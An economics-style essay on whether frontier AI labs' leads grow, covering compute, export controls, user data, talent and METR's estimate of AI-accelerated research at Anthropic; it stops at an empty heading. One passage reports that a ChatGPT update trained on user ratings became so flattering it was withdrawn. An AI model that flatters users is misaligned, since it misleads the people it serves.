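A leader that can afford to outspend its rivals may have little reason to do so. Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1962, describing what economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $6 billion a year from its present model and would earn $10 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $4 billion a year, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer that could take the whole market would gain the full $10 billion, so it has more reason to invest.

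Arrow assumed that the monopolist would keep its $6 billion if it did nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, the leader and an entrant bid for an innovation that only one of them can have, such as a patent. If the leader wins, it keeps its monopoly and earns $10 billion. If the entrant wins, the two compete, and the leader might earn $3 billion and the entrant $4 billion.

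The entrant will bid up to $4 billion, its whole gain from winning. The leader will bid up to $7 billion, the difference between the $10 billion it would earn as a monopolist and the $3 billion it would earn under competition. So the leader wins by bidding slightly more than $4 billion. It has the stronger incentive whenever monopoly profit is larger than the two firms' joint profit under competition, which here is $7 billion. It usually is larger, because competition drives prices down. But if the two products suited such different customers that the leader could earn $5 billion and the entrant $6 billion while competing, their joint profit would be $11 billion. The leader would then bid no more than $5 billion and lose to the entrant, which would bid up to $6 billion.

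The replacement effect is probably weak in AI, since a model loses customers quickly whether or not its owner replaces it. OpenAI released seven updates in the twenty months after GPT-4, some soon after a rival took first place. A company with a profitable older business that AI might displace has more reason to hesitate.

Gilbert and Newbery's model doesn't fit the contest to build frontier AI models very well either. No patent reserves the next frontier model for one company, so several rivals can each build their own, and no leader has a monopoly to protect. If three entrants like the one in the example were ready to enter, the leader would have to spend more than $12 billion to keep them all out, though it could lose at most $10 billion by letting them in. Uncertainty about the results of spending also matters. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the entrant may invest more than the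 leader if nobody knows when an innovation will succeed and the innovation would take the whole market. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used in training, reduce that uncertainty in AI but don't remove it.

Pre-emption makes more sense for scarce inputs. When chip factories are at full capacity, a sale to one buyer means another has to wait. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, so a few companies could buy up much of the supply. Korinek and Vipra thought early leaders had already secured scarce chips, data and staff in this way.

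However, no single lab was close to cornering the supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Some companies even supply their rivals. SpaceX, which owns a frontier lab, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. This suggests that SpaceX doesn't believe keeping those chips would win the race, unless it badly needs the income. The incentive to keep compute from rivals could get stronger as the labs grow, because once they use most of the world's compute, a lab will have to expand largely by taking compute from the others.

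### What slows the loop

Price competition can stop developers from earning enough on better models to buy the next round of chips. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. In the example of the two developers, that price would be $40, so even the large developer would recover none of the $2 billion spent on training.

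Prices have kept falling since. OECD data reported by 防冷涂的腊 show that the quality-adjusted price of text models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The venture capitalist Tunguz argues in *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) that models have become a commodity. OpenAI cut the price of one model, Luna, by more than 80 percent to win customers, and frontier models' share of usage fell from 53 percent in August to the mid-forties. He also finds that prices fell 41 percent while usage rose 50 percent. If both figures cover the same customers, those customers' spending fell by more than a tenth.

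Anthropic's second-quarter profit is hard to reconcile with pure Bertrand competition, which would have kept it from recovering its research costs. Customers must still be paying extra for quality, reliability or to avoid the trouble of switching. A price war might not help followers in the end. Only the large developer in the example can survive at $70, so low prices could slow the loop for a few years and then leave fewer companies in it.

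Renting chips helps followers more clearly. A new lab with enough money can get them without spending years building data centres, and cloud companies want the business. But a lab that rents depends on its supplier. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and a cloud company that owns a lab may give its own researchers priority when chips are short.

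Chips also age fast, so the advantage of owning a large stock of them fades. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from its new B300 chip and less than a tenth from the H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than all the compute OpenAI was using nine months earlier. The gains from newer chips are even larger for running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold growth with a rise of only 2.6 times in raw computing power.

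Suppose the leader has 200,000 chips and the follower 100,000, and over the next year each buys new chips with the computing power of 250,000 old ones. The leader's advantage falls from two to one to about 1.3 to one. The gap narrows this way only if the follower can match the leader's spending. If it can't, fast ageing makes the follower's position worse, because it has to keep replacing chips it could barely afford the first time.

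Investors who back several labs also slow concentration, since they keep followers in business. Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in OpenAI, Inflection and the French developer Mistral. Google owns DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic. Such investors don't need one lab to beat the others, and a supplier like Nvidia benefits from having many customers. OpenAI evidently saw this as a problem, and in its October 2024 funding round it insisted that investors not back its rivals. But if the same few companies own stakes in every lab, control may become more concentrated even though the number of labs stays the same.

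### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, which depend on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | More developers reach the frontier, and value moves to applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large companies sell much the same product, and value moves to infrastructure |
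| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialist fields | Low | Many separate frontiers, led by whoever has the right data and industry ties |
| Big AI | No | High | A few large companies hold the frontier and earn oligopoly profits |

The whole loop operates only in the Big AI scenario. If models are interchangeable, a better one doesn't earn much more, so the leader gets no extra money to reinvest. If capital requirements are low, the extra money doesn't buy a position that others can't reach. Gahntz finds that only the Big AI scenario supports the assumptions behind the frontier labs' enormous valuations.

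The evidence from 2026 looks most like the Brent Crude AI scenario, named after the benchmark price for oil. Prices are falling and users move between services, but competing at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's growth is the best evidence for the Big AI scenario, since customers seem willing to pay a lot for a model they prefer. The market could also shift from Brent Crude AI to Big AI if rivals dropped out because they couldn't recover their costs, since the survivors might then stop cutting prices.

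Gahntz, who advises the Economic Democracy Fund and favours a more open market, finds a risk of concentration in all four scenarios, though in different places. Suppliers of chips and compute benefit in every scenario, even Generic AI, where the labs have little power.

### Export controls

If the leading country can block chip sales to a follower, it doesn't have to outbid the follower for them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In terms of Sytsma's model, such a policy acts directly on the hardware gap, rather than through the richer bloc reinvesting its income.

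The hardware gap between the United States and China is wide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has just three of the more than 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction.

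A different estimate from Epoch AI gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Smugglers may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including those 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8 percent. Trade statistics show some signs of this smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

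It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. But firms such as Alibaba and Tencent have other income to spend, and the scale of the smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers wanted many more chips than they could get legally.

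Controls can also help the follower's own industry by giving it a protected market. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, after tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's sales. Still, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For now, the boost to Chinese chipmaking looks much smaller than the loss of imports. Policy could change the balance again. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China its more powerful H200 chip.

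America's huge advantage in compute has so far given it an average lead of only about seven months over China. This may be partly because Chinese labs also use chips outside China, which estimates of the compute inside China don't count. Epoch AI notes that American rules in early 2026 generally let Chinese labs rent these chips, with limits on who could rent them and for what use.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is too new to have affected the models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects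 the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all such access.

A delay like that would add to the time lead even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a lab's models are four months behind when they come out. If it releases one every six months, it is ten months behind just before the next release and seven months behind on average. If it releases one a year, it is sixteen months behind just before the next release and ten on average. Losing access would then put the lab about three months further behind on average, or more if it also had less compute for each model.

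## Data, users and talent

Many accounts of dominance in AI rely on data, because a follower with enough money can rent the same chips as the leader but can't rent the leader's users. In these accounts, a better model attracts more users, whose conversations become training data that improves the next model. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary of his work with Vipra, calls this "a virtuous cycle for incumbents", and the *International AI Safety Report* gives it as a reason for concentration in AI. Both assert the loop without measuring it. A similar argument is that the best researchers gather at the leading lab and keep it ahead.

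### Which data comes from users

Developers train models on four main kinds of data, and only one comes directly from the people who use the model.

| Kind of data | What a developer needs to get more | Does it grow with the number of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as websites | Programs that collect it, and licences where publishers demand them | No |
| Records of user interactions | People who use the model | Yes |
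| Paid expert data, such as answers that specialists write or rank | Money | Only through revenue |
| Automatically checkable tasks, such as code that must pass tests | Compute, and engineers to build the tasks | Only through revenue |

Labs that collected public text early have an advantage over newcomers. By 2024, 79 percent of American news sites blocked the crawlers that collect text for OpenAI, according to a survey that Korinek and Vipra cite. Labs that had already copied those pages still have them, while a newcomer must pay for them or do without. Korinek and Vipra also expected good public text to run out soon, which would make private collections more valuable. Google can train on YouTube, and xAI on the social network X. These collections grow as people use YouTube and X, so they help Google and xAI whether or not the companies' AI is any good.

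Developers can train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. This method suits code and mathematics and needs no users. Like expert data, it favours the developer with the most money, who may not have the most users.

### The loop in web search

User data widens a lead only if more users give the developer more useful data, the data improves the product, and the improvement attracts more users. Economists have tested this chain most closely in web search, where each click is evidence of which result was useful.

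Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to follow 43,991 search terms for which Bing had no record in the previous year. As people searched for a term, Bing's ranking improved and they clicked on the results more often. Each doubling of the data raised the click-through rate by roughly the same amount. Allcott and colleagues estimate that with Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Google had about eight times Bing's share of the market they studied, or three doublings, so each doubling adds only about 0.4 percentage points.

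Returns of this kind don't widen a lead by themselves. If a leader has eight times as many users as a follower and both double, the leader is still three doublings ahead, so the gap in quality stays the same. If each instead gains 10 million users, taking the leader from 80 million to 90 million and the follower from 10 million to 20 million, the gap narrows because the follower's data doubles while the leader's grows by an eighth. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a data loop can favour the firm that is behind if returns diminish quickly enough.

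The quality of Bing's results also had little effect on how many people used it. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 people and paid some of the Google users among them to try Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers combined this result with their estimate of how much extra data improves search results. They estimated that the data loop makes the effect of other changes on market shares only about 1 percent larger, so if a policy moved 10 percent of searches from Google to Bing, the extra data would move only about another 0.1 percent. Giving Bing all of Google's click data would leave Google's market share at 88.9 percent, the same as before. Allcott and colleagues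 call this part of their work speculative because their estimate of the benefit of extra data depends on strong assumptions.

Habit did more than data to keep people on the same search engine. In another group, Google users accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 46 percent of them were still using it two months later. Of those who kept it, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. A leader can therefore keep its users even if their data does little to improve its product.

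The outlook is worse for a very small competitor. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered 5,000 queries with twelve different amounts of its user data, from 0.1 percent to all of it. People rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 percent of the data, and Cliqz was about as good as Google. For rare queries, which made up 74 percent of traffic, Cliqz was much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

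The two results are compatible. A company with a thousandth of the leader's data is ten doublings behind, while Bing was only three behind. Like economies of scale, user data may therefore keep small entrants out of a market without letting one large company pull away from another.

A follower can sometimes benefit from data it doesn't have. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) studied a small Chinese search engine that took search suggestions from the market leader. In an experiment, more than 2.3 million users were randomly assigned to versions with or without the leader's suggestions. The click-through rate on suggestions was 4.6 percent lower without the leader's. An AI developer can benefit in a similar way by training its model on a stronger model's answers.

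Patrick Bajari and colleagues found in 2019 that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product got more accurate the longer Amazon had sold it, though each extra week of data helped less than the last. Adding data on more products made little difference.

### What users' conversations do for language models

Language models follow a similar pattern. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), four companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) accounted for 62.8 percent of the data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Adding a moderate amount of Arena data to a model's training raised its score on a closely related test by an estimated 112 percent, but barely improved its performance on other tasks. Access to users' votes can therefore make a developer look further ahead than it is.

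Meta has published the most complete account of a user-data loop in a real product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between August 2024 and April 2025, it released eight new versions and tested each for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven raised engagement, and the best result was a 19.4 percent increase in how much active users engaged.

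Meta clearly used its traffic to build a product that people used more, but the tests don't isolate what the traffic contributed. They compare each version with its predecessor, not with a version built without user data. The main training signal came from paid annotators, who judged conversations, including some sampled from real traffic. Signals such as whether someone kept chatting were too noisy to be the main signal. Meta had also made large gains before the public launch, cutting the share of replies that broke a character's instructions from 26.6 to 7.5 percent. The first version after launch reduced it only to 5.8 percent. A later version fitted the user data too closely, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent.

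Making a model more engaging doesn't necessarily make it more capable. A pre-launch version of Meta's chat model, already tuned for lively conversation, scored 50.5 percent on a hard mathematics test, while the general-purpose Llama model that Meta started from scored 68 percent.

Programming is a better test of whether users improve the abilities that matter at the frontier. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how programmers react to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users and can produce a new version in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are small but could add up over many cycles. Cursor still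 does most of its training in simulated coding environments, and it uses real people because they are harder to simulate than computers. The advantage of having real users may not last, because in *UserRL* (2025) models trained with language models acting as users, and in some evaluations the skills they learned carried over to real people.

Academic experiments on feedback have had mixed results. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains from training on real conversations, measured for each user separately. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, taking the complaints into account. Training on the rewritten answers helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. On one dataset, an automatic scorer that could see the complaint preferred the rewritten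 answer to one the stronger model wrote from scratch only 48 percent of the time, so the stronger model seems to have mattered more than the feedback.

User feedback is hard to use partly because people don't write it as training data. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message can mix a correction, a personal preference and a new request. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for answering requests the models should have refused.

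OpenAI, which has the most chatbot users, ran into the same problem in April 2025. It had plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but when it added them to the training of a ChatGPT update, they rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the update was so flattering that the company withdrew it. OpenAI said, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

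### Who gets the data, and who gets the users

More use of a model doesn't always give its developer more data. When another company builds a product on the model, that company may collect the feedback instead, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on the open weights of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, and the result ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A leader that sells its model through other companies' applications may be helping them become rivals.

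A better model does not always win users, either. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined usage on OpenRouter and found that users of the same application often used a mix of models. If people divide their requests between several developers, a better model can gain requests quickly, but its rivals keep collecting data from the same people. The OpenRouter data leave out apps such as ChatGPT, where habit is probably stronger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that customers buy a whole service, including tools, security and support. A follower with an equally good model may therefore fail to win customers, and a leader may keep them after its model has fallen behind.

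Economists have roughly measured the whole loop in search and found it weak between large rivals. For language models, companies have measured gains in their own products, but it is still an inference that those gains widen a lead over a competitor. Korinek and Vipra, who take the loop seriously, write that user data is "not the main source of quality gains". ChatGPT's falling share of chatbot visits also counts against a strong loop.

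The loop could strengthen as models take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because a user who returns after several hours judges a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Records of long, unusual jobs might be as hard for a newcomer to replace as Google's data on rare searches.

### Why researchers gather at the leader

Compute helps a leader hire, and so does a strong team. Korinek and Vipra note that people at frontier labs make one another more productive, which attracts more strong researchers. Working on the best-known model also helps a career, and shares in a company that seems to be winning may be worth more than a higher salary elsewhere. A newcomer often has to hire from the leaders and pay extra to persuade people to move. High pay doesn't quickly produce more experts, because the skills take years to learn.

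This pull has drawn people out of universities. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that 21 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and 73 percent in 2022. This shift leaves fewer people to teach the next generation, which could keep experts scarce.

Leading researchers are also concentrated by country, though less so than before. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It estimated that 42 percent of the top fifth of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022, down from 59 percent in 2019, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Counting published papers probably misses some researchers at secretive companies.

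The largest known pay offers of 2025 came from Meta, a follower whose models had fallen behind. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that they were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. A follower with another source of income, such as Meta's advertising, can use offers like these to pull talent away from the leader.

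People don't always move to the best-known company, either. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, even though OpenAI had far more users. It also found that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for at least two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

Studies of hiring can track where researchers move, but can't measure how much each one adds to a model. There is therefore fairly good evidence that leading labs attract researchers, but the claim that this makes their lead grow is only an assertion. This feedback loop would matter less if AI systems took over much of the researchers' work.

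### How researchers carry the lead away

Staff moves between labs tend to help the lab that is behind, even when equal numbers go each way. Suppose the leader knows twenty useful training methods and the follower knows fifteen of them. If the labs swap one experienced researcher each, the follower can learn up to five new methods, and the leader learns none.

This has become more important as labs have grown more secretive. According to Korinek and Vipra, most labs published their research fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, hiring has been one of the few ways to learn what a rival has discovered. By the time Meta published its account of the chatbot characters, three of the 22 authors had moved to OpenAI or xAI. Meta still had its user records, but some of the people who knew how to use them now worked for its competitors.

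Sometimes a group leaves to start a rival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and set up the company in 2021. According to Korinek and Vipra, they left because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. Tom Brown was the first author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws. The papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws were public, but few people had practical experience of training a model as large as GPT-3.

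Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round and released its first Claude model in March 2023. A year later it briefly held first place on the main leaderboard. By the end of 2025 it was using about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, by Epoch AI's estimate. The founders' departure from OpenAI didn't stop it from taking a large lead with GPT-4, but OpenAI lost the chance to stay that far ahead. It's impossible to tell from one case how much of this was due to the founders' knowledge and how much to the billions they later raised.

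Researchers who leave a leading lab are most dangerous to it when investors will pay for their chips, because know-how without compute has often not been enough to compete. Character.ai's founders left Google in 2021 to start their own company and returned in 2024 as part of a licensing deal. By contrast, xAI had Elon Musk's money and staff from several leading labs, and it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

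California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an employee of a San Francisco lab can quit and join or found a competitor the next day. Whole teams can leave at once, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. Trade-secret law still bars them from taking code or documents, but it is much harder to stop people from using what they remember.

The best evidence that such laws matter comes from outside AI. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that Michigan inventors then changed employers less often than inventors in states that still banned the agreements. The effect was strongest for people with specialised skills, which frontier AI researchers also have.

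Some AI researchers outside California do face non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. A one-year wait would have delayed Anthropic's start until about the beginning of 2022. A year is also longer than most recent estimates of how far ahead the leaders are, so by the time a researcher could join a rival, its staff might already know much of what the researcher knew on leaving.

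## AI that speeds up AI research

Labs are starting to use AI to do the work of AI researchers. A lab can expand this workforce by running more copies of a model, and the copies can't resign and join a rival. If they help build a better model, that model can do research faster still. Nearly all the extreme leads in Sytsma's simulations involved this loop.

By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading lab, Anthropic, but much less evidence that it was widening anyone's lead.

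### How the loop works

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops that could produce one. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips. Software here means everything that improves a model without adding computing power, such as training algorithms, fine-tuning and model-generated training data.

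Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work happens entirely on computers and labs can study how their own researchers do it. An AI system proposes a change to how the lab trains its models, writes the code and tests it in a small experiment. The lab puts the changes that work into its next model, which takes about three months to train. That model gets more research done on the same chips, and the cycle starts again. The other loops are slower, since a new chip design takes many months to reach production and a new factory takes years to build.

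The loop may still slow down, because good ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1, the AI workforce improves faster than the research gets harder, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

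Suppose AI does all the research, the lab adds no chips, and the first doubling of software quality takes three months. A simple calculation gives the time needed for each of the next three:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 months | 8.5 months | 24 months | 68 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.4 months | 2.1 months |
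| 3.6 | 3 months | 1.8 months | 1.1 months | 0.7 months |

These values, apart from 1, come from an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that Forethought cites. Their central figure is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could almost stall within a year or soon go faster than a lab can train new models. Forethought also cites Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for efficiency gains in several areas of AI. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent, before allowing for obstacles such as regulation or war. It guesses, very roughly, that software could become a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, or about 40 doublings.

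### Chips for experiments

Research depends on chips for testing ideas as well as on better AI, but the table only accounts for better AI. In a simple economic model that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, research effort is the square root of their product, so quadrupling labour on the same chips only doubles research effort.

If doubling labour counts as only half a doubling of research effort, an r measured with labour and chips growing together must be above 2, not 1, for the loop to accelerate while the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is for cognitive work alone, so its threshold is still 1.

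Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a stricter view held by some economists, in which the scarcer input limits how fast work gets done. Extra bakers can't make more bread once the ovens are full. If chips limited AI research in the same way, automating the labour would hardly speed it up once every chip was in use.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied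 internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

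The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Outsiders who see only released models could miss an acceleration while it is happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, could explain the results from released models without any other change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that explanation hard to sustain, and the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

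METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

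Readers can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, that evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The 80 percent figure therefore rests largely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

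Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

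The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

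Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

The share of research work that AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help substantially with the work that people still lead.

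Judgement about what to try next may be harder to automate than coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers' choices rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, so this is more direct evidence of automation than the amount of code Claude writes, though Anthropic was testing its own model.

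### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a METR employee who didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI capability comes from more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of that progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. She then uses the square-root model, in which labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that doubling progress now requires about 10 times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report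 a speed-up of about 12.

The result depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, tripling the rate of software progress would take about 5 times as much labour instead of 9. Cotra's figure gets some support from its agreement with the staff's own reports, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Davidson finds METR's assessment stronger evidence that AI will soon automate AI research than that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three links:

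- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** Progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strict bottleneck view. Chips could still become the limit later, and some new algorithms may work only with larger training runs.
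- **More research produces better AI.** This link looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent progress came from methods that happened to work well.

He concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but that it "could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. In Cotra's simple extrapolation, if the speed-up compounds, it leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. They differ mostly on whether a limit appears before then, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks that would help to settle it.

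The present speed-up is larger than some forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Faster progress at other labs

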